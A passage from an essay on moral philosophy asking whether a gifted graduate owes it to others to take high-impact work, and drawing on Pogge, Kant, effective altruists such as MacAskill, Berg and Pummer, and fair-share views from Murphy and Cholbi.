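That she doesn't deserve her talent doesn't by itself show that she owes more, because, as Päivänsalo points out, other people haven't done anything to deserve its benefits either. Cohen offered a stronger principle. The political philosopher David Miller quotes him as saying that egalitarians aim "to eliminate involuntary disadvantage", by which he meant disadvantage that doesn't reflect a person's own choices. If that is the aim, lucky people should presumably go on helping for as long as bad luck leaves others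 worse off. This could demand a great deal of them, but they could often meet the demand by giving money. In his lecture *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, Cohen said that rich egalitarians could use high earnings to promote equality, so the hard question was about what they kept. He admitted that he was much richer than the average person in Britain and gave away only a small fraction of his income. He also warned that whether someone has failed in an obligation is a separate question from how much blame they deserve for it.

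### Injustice

Carens imagines a doctor or nurse from a poor country who is told she ought to stay and asks, "Why should I be the one to bear the burdens?" She argues that her country's health needs are partly the product of an unjust world order that she did little to create, and asks why doctors from rich countries don't have a duty to come. Her argument places the duty on people who gain from injustice rather than on people who received training. If she is right, people who work for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières are only doing their duty, and doctors who stay at home in rich countries are failing in theirs. Carens sympathises with her but doesn't claim to have a clear answer.

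Thomas Pogge's argument for such a debt starts from a premise that even libertarians can accept. As Parr sets it out, people have a duty not to harm others unduly, and to compensate them if they do. Pogge gives three reasons for thinking that citizens of rich countries are involved in harming the global poor. The institutions that govern trade, loans and investment often work against poor people. Some countries have taken more than their fair share of the world's natural resources. And today's inequalities are largely the result of a violent history in which the winners broke moral and legal rules on a massive scale.

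This debt can be more demanding than a duty to rescue. A factory owner who poisons a river must compensate the fishermen even if it costs him more than he would have to give a stranger. Parr draws the same conclusion about Pogge's argument, under which people must bear burdens as large as the harm they are responsible for.

One person's responsibility may be small, however. Suppose, for illustration, that unfair rules cost poor people $300 billion a year and that a billion people in rich countries share the responsibility equally. Each would owe $300 a year, which Mara could pay out of her orchestra salary. Her share would be larger if it included harm from earlier decades, or if people owed in proportion to their gains or influence. But under this argument, being good at mathematics does not in itself increase what a person owes. An heir to a mining fortune with ordinary abilities might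 owe millions more than a brilliant graduate from Malawi, who might owe nothing.

The argument also depends on what counts as harm. People who believe world trade has left the poor better off than they would otherwise have been may deny owing any compensation. Päivänsalo replies that rules can be unfair, and leave the winners owing something, even if the poor gain from them in some respects.

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011, published after her death), the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that everyone who takes part in an unjust social process shares a responsibility for changing it. Someone who buys clothes from sweatshops, for example, shares responsibility for how the clothing industry works. She thought it was a mistake to approach injustices of this kind by looking for each person's share of the guilt. In her view, people with more power over the process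 have more responsibility. So do the people it privileges, because they can adapt to change without serious hardship. This brings her close to the argument from ability, since their responsibility depends partly on how little they would lose. She thought people should meet the responsibility by organising with others to reform institutions. Mara could do that as a musician, although some jobs would give her much more influence than others.

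The philosopher Brian Berkey comes closer to arguing for a duty to work in a 2025 article on social entrepreneurship. He uses the term to mean running a for-profit business with a real commitment to social value or justice. He starts from the claim that justice entitles everyone to basics such as food, shelter and health care. (Nozick denied this, and Rawls thought justice was about fair institutions rather than such outcomes.) People can't have food unless somebody grows it, transports it and sells it near where they live. So Berkey argues that if justice requires that everyone has food, it also requires that somebody does this work.

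Berkey takes this last step from Lucas Stanczyk, who would let states require doctors to work for a time in places that lack them. Berkey points out that people could avoid such a rule by never training as doctors. A state could prevent this only by conscripting people into medical school, which he thinks would plainly be unjust. He concludes that individuals must bear part of the obligation themselves, by voluntarily doing some of the necessary work or taking on an equally significant burden that helps get it done. Someone might do this by opening a shop that sells healthy, affordable food in a poor district that has none. If the shop fails, its owner may have lost her savings and still not have met her obligation, because justice requires that people actually get the food.

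Suppose the shop makes its owner rich instead. Many people would feel uneasy about her keeping the money. But they would let a talented chef open an expensive restaurant and keep her profits, even if she could have served a poor neighbourhood without giving up much. Berkey thinks it makes no sense to be stricter with the shopkeeper, who has done far more for people in need. To be consistent, we must either let the shopkeeper keep her profits or require everyone to choose a career largely by how much it would help the unjustly disadvantaged and to give away a good part of their earnings. Berkey thinks the second, more demanding view has more in its favour than most people recognise, but he doesn't argue that it is true.

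His argument gives work a more important place than Pogge's does, but it still doesn't show that Mara herself must do the work her society needs. If a village needs a well, somebody ought to dig it, but it doesn't follow that any particular villager must. Mara could pay someone else to dig it. If she were the only person who knew how, she might have to do it herself, but then her duty would come from her skill rather than from anything she had received.

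### Talent going to waste

Immanuel Kant thought people have a duty to develop their talents. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described a comfortable man with a useful gift who would rather enjoy himself than improve it. Kant accepted that a world in which everyone did the same could exist, but he thought no rational being could want it, because developed abilities are useful for all sorts of purposes. He classed this as an imperfect duty that the man owes to himself.

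A duty to develop one's talents would give Mara little reason to join the malaria programme, since playing in an orchestra would develop a talent too. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant left people to decide for themselves whether a trade, commerce or a learned profession suited them. He thought they should make themselves useful to the world, but he didn't ask them to find the work in which they would be most useful.

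Robb (2017), in *The Nature and Value of Talent*, doubts that Kant can establish even this much. She defines a talent as a high level of potential for a particular skill, which a person shows by becoming excellent at it. She objects that nothing in Kant's theory makes talents more important than ordinary competence. If Mara needs developed abilities to act well, decent French and some practical sense might serve her as well as brilliance at mathematics. Robb also argues that developing a talent is good for people only if they endorse the commitments it takes, or would endorse them after proper reflection. A gifted gymnast who hates training and doesn't want to compete may gain nothing by carrying on, and Robb thinks a theory that required her to do so would be too demanding.

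Rutger Bregman thinks too many bright graduates disappear into a "Bermuda Triangle of talent" made up of consulting, finance and corporate law, according to Stanford GSB's *Power to Truth*, a report of his conversation with the finance professor Anat Admati. He grants that some of this work is useful, but he is concerned with other people's needs and wants more of these graduates working on the most urgent problems. He co-founded the School for Moral Ambition in 2024, inspired by the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader. By Bregman's account, a third of Harvard Law School applied to work for Nader at one point, and Nader's group influenced more than two dozen federal laws.

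The Stanford report sums up Bregman's message as a question: "What are you doing with the talent you've been given?" The word "given" suggests a debt, though it's hard to say who is owed. Bregman objects that a young consultant could be doing something much more valuable with her time, not that she has failed to repay her teachers. If the world had no urgent problems left, her job would no longer be a waste in his sense, even though she would have received just as much. So his argument is a version of the argument from ability, applied to people with unusually good prospects. It is also less strict about work than the title *Moral Ambition* might suggest, because the public pledge he advises students to make could be to give part of their future income to good causes or to leave consulting after a set time.

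### Where the debts lead

Suppose the taxpayers of Mara's home state spent $60,000 on her degree and she owes it back. A clinic in her home town needs someone to run its waiting lists, and she could repay the taxpayers by working there for less than she would earn elsewhere. The malaria programme would do far more good, but it would do nothing for the people she owes. If you owe a friend $500 and send the money to a charity that saves lives, you may have done something admirable, but you still owe your friend $500. Unless the taxpayers agree to let Mara help people abroad instead, her debt counts in favour of the clinic.

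The debt would also end once it was repaid. Mara might repay it through ordinary taxes before she was 35, and much sooner as a trader than as a musician. After that, her schooling would give her no further reason not to join the orchestra, no matter how many people still had malaria.

A debt for injustice is more likely to give Mara a reason to support the malaria programme. If Pogge is right that global rules harm poor people in general, the people she owes and the people the programme treats will overlap a good deal. But compensation should go to those who suffered the harm, and they may not be the people she could help at the lowest cost. Under Cohen's egalitarianism, there are no particular people to repay in the ordinary sense, so Mara has more freedom to help wherever need is greatest. Even then, reducing disadvantage may not do the most good. Mara might have to choose between a small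 benefit to people who are very badly off and a much larger one to people who are slightly less so, and an egalitarian has some reason to prefer the smaller benefit.

An appeal to debts can strengthen the argument from ability against the objection that helping demands too much. Mara's love of music may be a good enough reason not to make a large gift to strangers. It is a much weaker reason not to repay what she owes, just as growing fond of driving a borrowed car doesn't entitle a man to keep it. So if she does owe something to the global poor, she may have to make sacrifices that the weak version of Singer's principle would let her refuse. Brock doesn't go this far, because she rules out unreasonable sacrifices even for people whose training the public paid for. And if Mara could settle her debt with a few hundred dollars a year, she wouldn't have to give up a place in the orchestra.

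A debt can even be a reason to turn down high-impact work. Suppose a nurse has just finished her training in Malawi, at public expense and under a contract of the kind Brock describes. An international organisation offers her a job working on vaccination campaigns in several other countries, where she would save more lives than on a ward at home. If only impact mattered, she should take the job. But if she owes her country a year of work, she ought to complete it or buy herself out of the contract before taking such a job.

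## The effective altruist view: a duty or an opportunity

Effective altruism is a movement and research project that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. It grew partly out of Singer's 1972 argument, but not all effective altruists think everyone has a duty to take the most useful career they can. The closest thing the movement has to an official definition includes no duties, and its members have disagreed about whether they have any, though some believe in demanding ones.

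### A project, not a set of moral claims

MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, defines the movement as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. By "good" he tentatively means well-being, counting everyone's equally.

The words "a given amount" make MacAskill's definition much less demanding than it sounds. People can do more good by contributing more resources or by using what they contribute more effectively, and the definition covers only the second. The definition alone would allow Mara to spend only an hour a week on the project.

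MacAskill compares writing the definition to engineering. He wanted a concept that people with very different moral views could use, so he left out any claim about how much everyone must sacrifice, which would have put many of them off. The definition therefore isn't evidence that Mara has no duty. MacAskill opens the chapter by saying that, with so many severe problems in the world, "surely we have a responsibility to do something about them".

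Singer's view does include duties. In a 2015 statement that MacAskill quotes, he wrote that to live a minimally ethical life, people must use much of what they can spare to improve the world, and that a fully ethical life means doing the most good possible. Even on this view, Mara doesn't necessarily act wrongly if she takes a less useful job than she could, because she could fall short of a fully ethical life and still live a minimally ethical one.

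MacAskill's earlier paper on careers ranks them by how much *altruistic* reason a person has to choose them, and this ranking isn't a list of duties either. The top career is the one she should choose insofar as she ought to be altruistic or wants to be. How much she would have to sacrifice doesn't affect the order. If Mara's ranking is trading, then the malaria programme, then the orchestra, trading stays first even if she learns that it would make her miserable, though she may no longer have a duty to do it. To work out her duty from the ranking, she also needs a view about how much she must give up.

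### What members said

MacAskill also left duties out because members of the movement disagreed about them. A 2017 survey asked 1,843 of them whether they thought of effective altruism more as an opportunity or as an obligation. MacAskill reports that 37.7 per cent chose "opportunity" and 56.5 per cent chose "moral duty" or "obligation". In 2015, when people could also answer "both", 42 per cent chose that, 34 per cent "opportunity" and 21 per cent "obligation".

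These figures are about a decade old and come from people who chose to take part, not from a random sample. They can't show whether opinion changed between the two years, because the organisers changed the possible answers. They also don't show what people thought they had a duty to do. Somebody who chose "moral duty" could have been thinking of giving away a tenth of her income, with no view about careers.

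In a separate 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent said the definition of effective altruism shouldn't include a requirement to make sacrifices, and 12.5 per cent said it should. The philosopher Amy Berg takes this as a sign that leaders and members disagreed starkly. In *Why Ten Percent?* (2023), she treats the leaders' answer as a reasonable guide to whether they saw effective altruism as optional. But the question was about a definition, and a leader could believe in a very demanding duty and still want to leave it out of the definition to work with people who didn't believe in it.

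### Strict about where, lax about how much

Berg mainly examines a mismatch in what effective altruists ask of donors. They hold that people should give wherever their money does the most good, which rules out nearly every charity. Yet they usually ask for only 10 per cent of income, a figure that MacAskill himself has called "totally arbitrary". Berg finds this strange in a movement that prides itself on rational argument. She considers six possible explanations and concludes that none fully justifies the mismatch.

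One argument is that there is a natural standard for where to give, namely the best charity, but not for how much. Berg doubts both claims. The charity evaluator GiveWell was recommending four top charities, not one, and it is hard to tell how much suffering each dollar relieves. Many effective altruists are also utilitarians, who do have a natural standard for how much to give, much like the strong version of Singer's principle. It would require most members to give far more than a tenth.

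Berg thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that asking for more would drive people away. She is also unconvinced by MacAskill's suggestion that the movement should concentrate on research into what works and leave aside how much people must give. That focus would explain the mismatch, but it would leave most members with little to do, since far more people can donate a tenth of their income than can run a randomised trial.

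Berg's longest argument is against the idea that effective altruism is only a project. People can make pottery a career, do it twice a year or never do it at all, without doing anything wrong. If effective altruism were like that, there would be no reason to ask people for 10 per cent instead of 1 or 75, or to criticise people with other projects. But Singer has criticised the entertainment mogul David Geffen's huge gift to the Lincoln Center, a performing arts centre in New York, and Berg reads him as saying that the gift was wrong. She takes this objection from Berkey, who argues in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* that the movement has moral commitments, including the view that other people's needs give us strong reasons to help them, wherever they live.

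Another explanation is that giving away more would alienate people from their own lives and values. Berg replies that being told where to give can be just as alienating. A mother whose child survived cancer might gladly give 20 per cent of her income to research on childhood cancers, but feel no connection to the cause if she were asked to give 10 per cent to fight a parasitic disease.

The remaining explanation is that people are free not to help but must help effectively if they do. Berg thinks this could justify the mismatch but would satisfy hardly anyone, because opponents of utilitarianism would find it too utilitarian and supporters would find it not utilitarian enough. She concludes that effective altruists should ask people to give more rather than relax their standard for where to give, since relaxing it would mean abandoning the aim of helping others as much as possible.

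### Does the same mismatch apply to careers?

Berg writes about donations and leaves the question of careers open. Two of Berkey's lists suggest part of an answer. His list of things effective altruists do and encourage includes choosing a career for the good its work or earnings can do. His list of things they criticise includes buying unnecessary luxuries, giving to the local opera house and donating without looking at the evidence, but no choice of career. Going by these lists, effective altruists would criticise a donor for giving money to Mara's orchestra, but not necessarily Mara for playing in it.

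There is a good reason to treat donations and careers differently. A donor can decide how much to give separately from where to give it. A $1,000 donation costs Mara $1,000 whether it buys mosquito nets or cellos. But when she chooses a job, she also chooses her salary, the city she lives in and what she does all day. A rule that she must work wherever she would do the most good would therefore also determine how much she had to give up, which might be nearly everything she cares about. So effective altruists can't require her to take the job that does the most good and still let her decide how much to sacrifice, unless the requirement covers only part of her working life.

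The philosopher Theron Pummer has proposed a limit that could work this way. Sinclair's *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others* quotes his view that many people must spend at least a tenth of their time and money on helping others, and that those who do only this minimum must do it as cost-effectively as they can. If "time" means working time, a tenth of an 80,000-hour career is 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Mara could spend four years at the malaria programme and 36 in the orchestra, or do half a day a week of unpaid work for the programme throughout her career.

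Pummer would also sometimes let donors support a cause they care about that is half as effective, provided they give twice as much. For Mara, that might mean eight years in work that was half as useful. Berg points out that giving more can't always make up for a large gap in effectiveness. If an arts charity does less than a tenth as much good as the best charity, a donor would have to give it more than her whole income to make up the difference. Similarly, if a year at the malaria programme did more than ten times as much good as a year in the orchestra, forty years in the orchestra wouldn't make up for the four years Mara hadn't spent at the programme.

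### Free not to help, but not free to help much less

Pummer, in *Whether and Where to Give*, defends the idea of a conditional duty with a story about two runaway trains. One is heading for a stranger, and the other for a hundred strangers. You can stop either train, but not both, and you would lose an arm doing it. Pummer thinks that you may do nothing or save the hundred, but that it would be wrong to save the one.

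He draws from this the general principle that it is wrong to choose an act much worse than another you could have done, if the better act would require no greater sacrifice from you and everything else is equal. He counts any loss to a person's well-being, projects, relationships or personal concerns as a sacrifice.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan found it hard to believe that the only person who does any good here could be the only one who acts wrongly. Pummer replies that whether an act is wrong can depend on the alternatives. If there were only one train and one stranger, giving up an arm to save her would be permissible. But if you could save a hundred people by giving up the same arm, someone who saves her alone deliberately refuses to do much more good for no greater sacrifice.

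A donor who cares slightly more about guide dogs than about preventing blindness in poor countries could easily escape the principle as it stands by saying that giving to the second cause would be a slightly greater sacrifice for her. Pummer therefore changes the story so that you lose your arm whether you save the one or the hundred, but saving the hundred also gives you a mild sore throat. It still seems wrong to save the one, so he extends the principle to cases where the better act requires a slightly greater sacrifice. He might exempt people who are very badly off or who have already made large sacrifices to help others, but he says most affluent people are in neither group.

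Berkey argues that this extension brings back a duty to help. Under the stronger principle, it is wrong to do something much worse when the better act would take only slightly more sacrifice, and doing nothing can be the much worse act. Mara would then have to take the malaria job if she would be almost as happy there as in the orchestra, even if she had never intended to help anyone. That is very close to Bruno-Niño and Werner's Position to Benefit principle.

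Joe Horton, another philosopher who defends a conditional duty, raised a further difficulty, which he called the all or nothing problem. Suppose you can save two children by sacrificing both your arms, or save only one of them by making the same sacrifice. It seems permissible to save neither and wrong to save only one. But if people ought to do what is permissible instead of what is wrong, then someone who is willing to save one child but not both ought to let both die, which is terrible advice.

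Horton's solution is that if you are willing to lose your arms for one child, you can't use the loss of your arms as an excuse for not saving both. You then ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought to save one. In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), Pummer raises two difficulties for this solution. The solution implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice to help others ever does more than duty requires, because being willing to make the sacrifice creates the duty. It also requires less of people who are unwilling to help anybody.

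Pummer thinks the mistake is to infer what someone ought to do, once she has ruled out the best option, from which options are permissible and which are wrong. He imagines two buttons, each of which would save the same hundred children but drop you into a pit of burning coals. One of them would also save another child's foot. It would be wrong to press the button that doesn't save the foot, but absurd to tell someone about to press it that she should let the hundred children die. Pummer says that if you are not going to do the best thing, you may do the next best.

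Thomas Sinclair rejects the assumption behind these arguments. In *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?* (2018), he calls Pummer and Horton's approach half-hearted because it treats doing the most good as the default and lets people do less mainly when doing more would require too great a sacrifice. Someone who rejects utilitarianism more thoroughly can deny that default and hold that people in danger may have claims we have a duty to meet, but that we are otherwise free to do less good than we could. The conditional duty might then apply to some rescues but not to all charitable work. If Mara were choosing between a youth choir and a local museum, and nobody had a claim on her help in either place, she could pick the less useful one. In *Suboptimal charity*, Horton and Pummer reply that they can revise their arguments so that non-utilitarians can accept them too.

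In a later reply to Pummer's book, Sinclair goes further and doubts that failing to donate is usually the same kind of wrong as leaving a child in a pond. He imagines George, who dials a wrong number, hears a stranger in another state collapse, and must call an ambulance despite the distance. A cyclist who rides past a small child in danger without noticing her doesn't commit the same kind of wrong, even though the child is close by. Sinclair thinks the difference is whether a person has engaged with someone's plight, and that most potential donors haven't. He recognises the objection that failing to engage can itself be wrong. If it were never wrong, his view would have an awkward result for careers. Mara might acquire a duty by spending a summer in a malaria clinic, while a classmate who avoided the subject would not.

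### Someone who has already decided to help

Suppose Mara has decided against both trading and music and wants to work for a charity. The malaria programme and another charity each offer her $60,000 in the same city, and she would enjoy the jobs equally. After allowing for what somebody else would do in her place, she expects to prevent a hundred serious illnesses a year at the malaria programme and two at the other charity. If Pummer is right, it would be wrong for her to choose the other charity, although it might not have been wrong to join the orchestra.

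Few real choices are this simple. If the malaria job is abroad and her father is ill, taking it would require a much greater sacrifice from her than the other job, and Pummer's principle wouldn't apply. Large enough differences in the daily work could have the same effect. The conditional duty therefore applies to a much smaller proportion of career choices than of donations. It is more likely to apply to choices within a career, such as which of two equally interesting topics a medical researcher studies, or which charity a lawyer helps for free.

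It also matters whether Mara can still change her mind. On Pummer's view, she can decide to join the orchestra after all if she can't bear to give up music. But he suggests it may be wrong to back out merely to avoid wrongly choosing the less useful charity, when she could avoid that just as easily by choosing the better one. On Horton's stricter view, she can't use her love of music as an excuse for not taking the malaria job if she is still willing to give up music to work for a charity.

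Once the orchestra has given Mara's place to somebody else, she has made the sacrifice. Pummer mentions Shelly Kagan's case of someone who has already run into a burning building and can save either a child or a parrot at no further risk. He was free to stay outside, but that doesn't justify saving the parrot instead of the child. Similarly, the music career Mara lost would no longer give her a reason to choose the less useful charity.

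### The language of opportunity

People at Giving What We Can tried describing the pledge as an obligation and as an opportunity, and found that "opportunity" persuaded far more people, though MacAskill describes this evidence as anecdotal. Thinking of high-impact work as an opportunity may also make people less anxious about it. Suppose Mara goes to a party where everyone else seems to be working on something enormously important. If she sees such work as an obligation, she may feel that something is wrong with her and become too anxious to think clearly about her options. She could instead see it as an opportunity, more like a banknote on the pavement that it would be sensible to pick up but not wicked to leave.

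Mara might suspect that calling high-impact work an opportunity rather than a duty is a trick, since she will feel much the same pressure if the people at the party admire her only when she takes a high-impact job. They could answer that they wouldn't think badly of her for joining the orchestra, and that being encouraged feels very different from being blamed. This is a fair answer if it is true, which depends on how they treat her afterwards.

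The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes this idea more exact in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023). He describes moral guidance for choosing among options that all go beyond the call of duty. Each option is admirable, but some are better than others. A person who picks a worse one makes a kind of practical mistake, but nobody else is entitled to criticise her for it. This answers part of Berg's objection to treating effective altruism as a project, because an effective altruist could say that Geffen's gift did far less good than it could have without saying that he did anything wrong.

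But Chappell says it may be reasonable to criticise a comparatively wealthy person who gives nothing to charity, though not everyone who gives less than the ideal amount. He also leaves open whether people have stronger obligations to be effective. On this view, the language of opportunity fits Mara's choice between two useful jobs better than a decision to help nobody. Calling a rescue an opportunity doesn't make it optional, so anyone who thinks high-impact work is *only* an opportunity still has to explain how it differs from saving a child from drowning in a pond.

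## The view that the duty is limited and many jobs meet it

Mara could accept a duty to help strangers and still join the orchestra, if the duty is limited enough for a musician to meet. One suggestion is that the duty is imperfect, which leaves her free to decide how and when to help. Another is that she owes only her share of a task that belongs to everyone. People with ordinary jobs may even be doing what they owe already.

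### How much freedom an imperfect duty leaves

Kant said people must help others according to their means, but he thought morality can't specify precisely how or how much. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, treat these as two kinds of latitude. Mara clearly has the first, since she could give money, teach or work for the malaria programme. The second is harder to interpret. If morality can't specify how much she must do, it presumably can't require her to do as much as possible, but Kant may have meant only that it can't set an exact amount.

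Scholars also disagree about whether a person may decline to help simply because she would rather do something else. In the *Groundwork*, Kant defined a perfect duty as one that allows no exceptions for inclination. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* takes this to suggest that imperfect duties do allow them. Baron and Fahmy do not rely on this definition, because Kant said he used it only to arrange his examples, and because he wrote in the same book that people should further others' ends as far as they can.

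If the latitude is wide enough, the duty requires almost nothing. Formosa and Sticker, in *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence*, consider someone whose policy is to help others once in her life. Kant asks whether a person could will that everyone follow her policy, and this one seems to pass, since people in distress would still have some hope of help. Formosa and Sticker think Kant's view as a whole is more demanding than that. On their reading, Mara may put her own ends first, but helping more would be more virtuous, and indifference to others would be a vice.

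In *Give Till It Hurts?*, Noggle (2009) offers a moderate version of the imperfect duty after rejecting two simpler ways to limit what people owe. One is to let people count their own interests as several times more important than a stranger's. Suppose learning the guitar matters a quarter as much to him as his eyesight, and the lessons cost $5,000. Early treatment for trachoma, a disease that can cause blindness, costs less than $2 a patient, so the same money would treat at least 2,500 people. To be free to take the lessons, he would have to count his own interests as 2,500 ÷ 0.25, or 10,000, times as important as theirs. At that rate, he could refuse to spend $1 on a bottle of water to stop a fire from ruining a stranger's $10,000 car.

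The other way to limit the duty is to set a maximum sacrifice, as Hooker does. Someone who had reached the maximum would be allowed to walk past a child drowning in a pond, even if saving her would only muddy his clothes. Hooker accepts this result because he sees no other way to stop morality from demanding too much.

Noggle instead says people must adopt the welfare of others as an "ultimate end", meaning one of the few aims central to their lives, like a parent's concern for a child. It doesn't have to be the only such aim. He imagines Amy, who says touring Europe and restoring her 1967 Mustang matter equally to her. She needn't spend the same amount on each. But if she keeps upgrading her hotels and never spends anything on the car, we would doubt she really cares about it. We would expect her to travel more cheaply and put some of the savings towards the car.

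Mara could therefore keep her music if it is one of her ultimate ends, but helping others would have to affect how she lives as a musician. She might rent a smaller flat and donate the difference, or spend her free mornings working for a charity. Helping would also take strong priority over things that matter less to her. A classmate who only slightly preferred the orchestra to the malaria programme would find it hard to justify turning the programme down.

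Nobody can say exactly how much help this requires, and Noggle thinks that is an advantage. A professor can usually tell whether a student is serious about philosophy without setting a number of books the student must read. Since the aim is never fully achieved, even someone who has given a great deal must still save a child drowning in a pond.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, Thomas Hurka objects that latitude explains little of the permission to refuse. If refusing to help when helping would cost almost nothing shows that a person hasn't adopted the end, then the cost of helping must be what permits her to refuse on other occasions. This seems right about Mara. Her freedom to choose how she helps doesn't explain why she may turn down the malaria job, but the loss of her music might.

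### Whether people with more have less latitude

Noggle thinks that desperately poor people owe little or nothing, moderately affluent people might owe something like the traditional tithe, and rich people owe large gifts. He makes a related point with the example of Jane, who wants to restore her bungalow. If she has an exhausting job and no spare money, she can leave the house untouched for years without showing that she has given up on restoring it, but the same neglect would suggest she had given up if she had plenty of time and money. Similarly, a person with no debts, good health and free evenings has fewer excuses for not helping.

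A person with more resources has less latitude about how much to help, but at least as much latitude about how to help. A cleaner with two jobs and no savings might be able to help only by minding a neighbour's children, while Mara could give money, use her mathematics or change careers. An imperfect duty can therefore be demanding for Mara without requiring her to take a particular job.

Kant was stricter about the rich. He wrote that a man with more than he needs should hardly think of his gifts as meritorious, because he sacrifices nothing to make them. He also thought that inequality of wealth came mostly from unjust government, and he asked whether a rich man's help to the needy deserved to be called beneficence. If such gifts are repayments, the rich man is much less free to withhold them. But this would be a debt of the kind Pogge describes, owed because of a person's wealth rather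 than their talent.

Stohr (2023), in *Kant, Vice, and Global Poverty*, argues from a Kantian position that the world's rich are indifferent to its poor partly because of vice, since self-love and self-conceit interfere with people's moral commitments. If she is right, affluent people have some reason to distrust their feeling that they have done enough, which is awkward for a duty that lets each person judge how much to do.

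### A share of everyone's task

The freedom to choose how to meet a duty makes more sense if the duty belongs to a group. The philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder proposes that groups hold imperfect duties, so the group must act but its members have some freedom over what each of them does. But each member then needs to know how much she must do, especially when others do nothing.

Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that a person's share of the work doesn't grow when others fail to do theirs. Suppose ten neighbours need to fill 1,000 sandbags before a flood, and each can fill 200. If everyone helps, each must fill 100. If five go home, a duty to do as much good as possible would require the other five to fill 200 each. On Murphy's principle, they must still fill only 100 each, although the wall will be half as high. He objects to utilitarianism because it requires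 people who do their share to take over the work of those who don't, not because it demands a lot.

In Singer's example of the £5 donations, Murphy would agree that the refugees needed more money but deny that someone who had given her £5 share had a duty to give more.

Under this principle, each person's fair share would still be large if a task required large sacrifices even with everyone helping. But programmes such as Mara's need a limited number of staff. If everyone who ought to help did so, most people could probably contribute money or a few hours a week, and only some would need to change careers, though the principle doesn't determine whether Mara would be one of them.

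### Cholbi on careers and jobs

Cholbi uses Murphy's idea to determine what people owe through their work. He first distinguishes a career, which is a kind of work such as accountancy, from a job, which is a particular arrangement for earning a living. When Cholbi was writing, Lionel Messi's career was football and his job was playing for Barcelona.

Cholbi thinks people may choose their careers largely as they like, as long as the career isn't wrong in itself, as an assassin's is. He compares the choice to marriage. Stella has proposed to Truman, who likes her, but not enough for the marriage to be good for him. She adores him, and her whole family and their friends are hoping for a wedding. Truman will devastate far more people if he refuses than if he accepts, but Cholbi thinks he has no duty to marry her, because marriage is an "identity-based" choice, one that determines who a person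 is and will become. He thinks choosing a career is too.

Truman may be free to refuse for other reasons. A marriage without love defeats much of the purpose of marriage, whereas someone who took up nursing out of duty can still be a good nurse. Truman's refusal would also disappoint people but wouldn't cause deaths. And Cholbi grants that many people don't identify with their work, so his argument is a weaker defense of a graduate who drifts into consulting because a firm recruited on campus than of Mara, who loves music.

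Cholbi holds jobs to a higher standard than careers. An architect can design prisons or housing for homeless people, and a neuroscientist who understands addiction can study how to treat it or how to make cigarettes more addictive. Cholbi thinks that, within a career, people should choose jobs that let them do their fair share to improve the world.

He then turns to Gina, the biochemist who must choose between research and lobbying. Her immunology research might eventually lead to treatments for unpleasant but not life-threatening diseases. The drug she would lobby for could prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year.

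Cholbi thinks Gina may take the research post. Besides the danger that one lobbying job would lead to another, he points out that several of her classmates could lobby just as well. This second point is hardly an objection to maximalism, because if a classmate would get the drug approved just as quickly, Gina would add very little by taking the lobbying job. A maximalist who counted only the difference she made might also tell her to do the research. The two views disagree if she would lobby much better than anyone else. But in the extreme case where only she could lobby successfully, Cholbi says it might be reasonable to require her to take the job.

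Cholbi also argues that if Gina's research helps to produce promising treatments, that alone will fulfill her share. But he thinks fair shares are larger for the fortunate, so Gina may owe more than some of her classmates. He warns readers who live comfortably in fairly just societies that they may owe more than they expect.

This duty is tied to resources, but it is far weaker than a duty to do the most good. Cholbi doubts that anyone can measure a fair share precisely, so any figures are only illustrative. Suppose an ordinary share is 2,000 hours of useful work over a lifetime, and Mara's advantages triple hers. She would owe 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. That would be a real burden, but it would leave about 37 years of a forty-year career for music.

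### Whether the line between careers and jobs holds

Mara's three offers are in three different careers, so Cholbi's standard for jobs doesn't help her choose among them. Suppose the most useful job in music does twice as much good as the least useful, and the malaria job does fifty times as much good as the most useful job in music. His standard would then apply to her choice between the two music jobs, but she would be free to ignore the much greater good the malaria job does.

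He gives a partial answer. Since good jobs are scarce, he says, people who can't find one that lets them do their share should make up the difference by volunteering or giving to charity. If the same applies to people who choose careers with few useful jobs, Mara may join the orchestra but must contribute her 6,000 hours, or the equivalent in money, outside it. This makes the view more consistent, but the duty is then to contribute a certain amount in any way, and it no longer matters much whether a decision is about a career or a job.

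The line between a career and a job within it is also hard to draw. Cholbi treats research and lobbying as two jobs within Gina's career, but if she loves laboratory work, moving to lobbying could change her life as much as leaving music would change Mara's. Someone else might care more about staying at one village school than about being a teacher. If people are free to choose careers because careers shape their identities, they should have the same freedom over any job that matters to them in that way, and less freedom over a career that doesn't.

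### When the other bystander walks away

Keith Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, tests the fair-share principle with a case in which two passers-by, Jane and John, find two children drowning. Saving each child would take only a small sacrifice, so Jane and John ought to save one each. John refuses. Jane saves one child and could easily save the other, but that would be more than her share. Murphy accepts that she doesn't have to save the second child.

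Few people find this believable. The second child is in just as much danger even though John was the one who should have helped. Cholbi's view has the same problem, since he counts it as an advantage that other people's selfishness can't increase what we owe.

Horton thinks the mistake is to treat fairness as an absolute limit. Murphy doubted that requiring people to make up for others is unfair in the usual sense, because the same principle applies to everyone. Horton answers with the example of a prisoner, Jake, who agrees to do a month's extra work for extra rations. When the month ends, the warden demands a second month before handing over the rations, and says Jake can't complain because all prisoners get the same treatment. But Jake can complain, because the warden has broken their agreement. Jane can likewise complain that she is doing John's work, even if the same rule applies to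 everybody.

But complaints about fairness can be weak or strong. Jane's is weak because saving the second child requires little extra sacrifice from her, and a child's life easily outweighs that. If the extra sacrifice were much greater, her complaint might outweigh the reason to save the second child, even though somebody would die.

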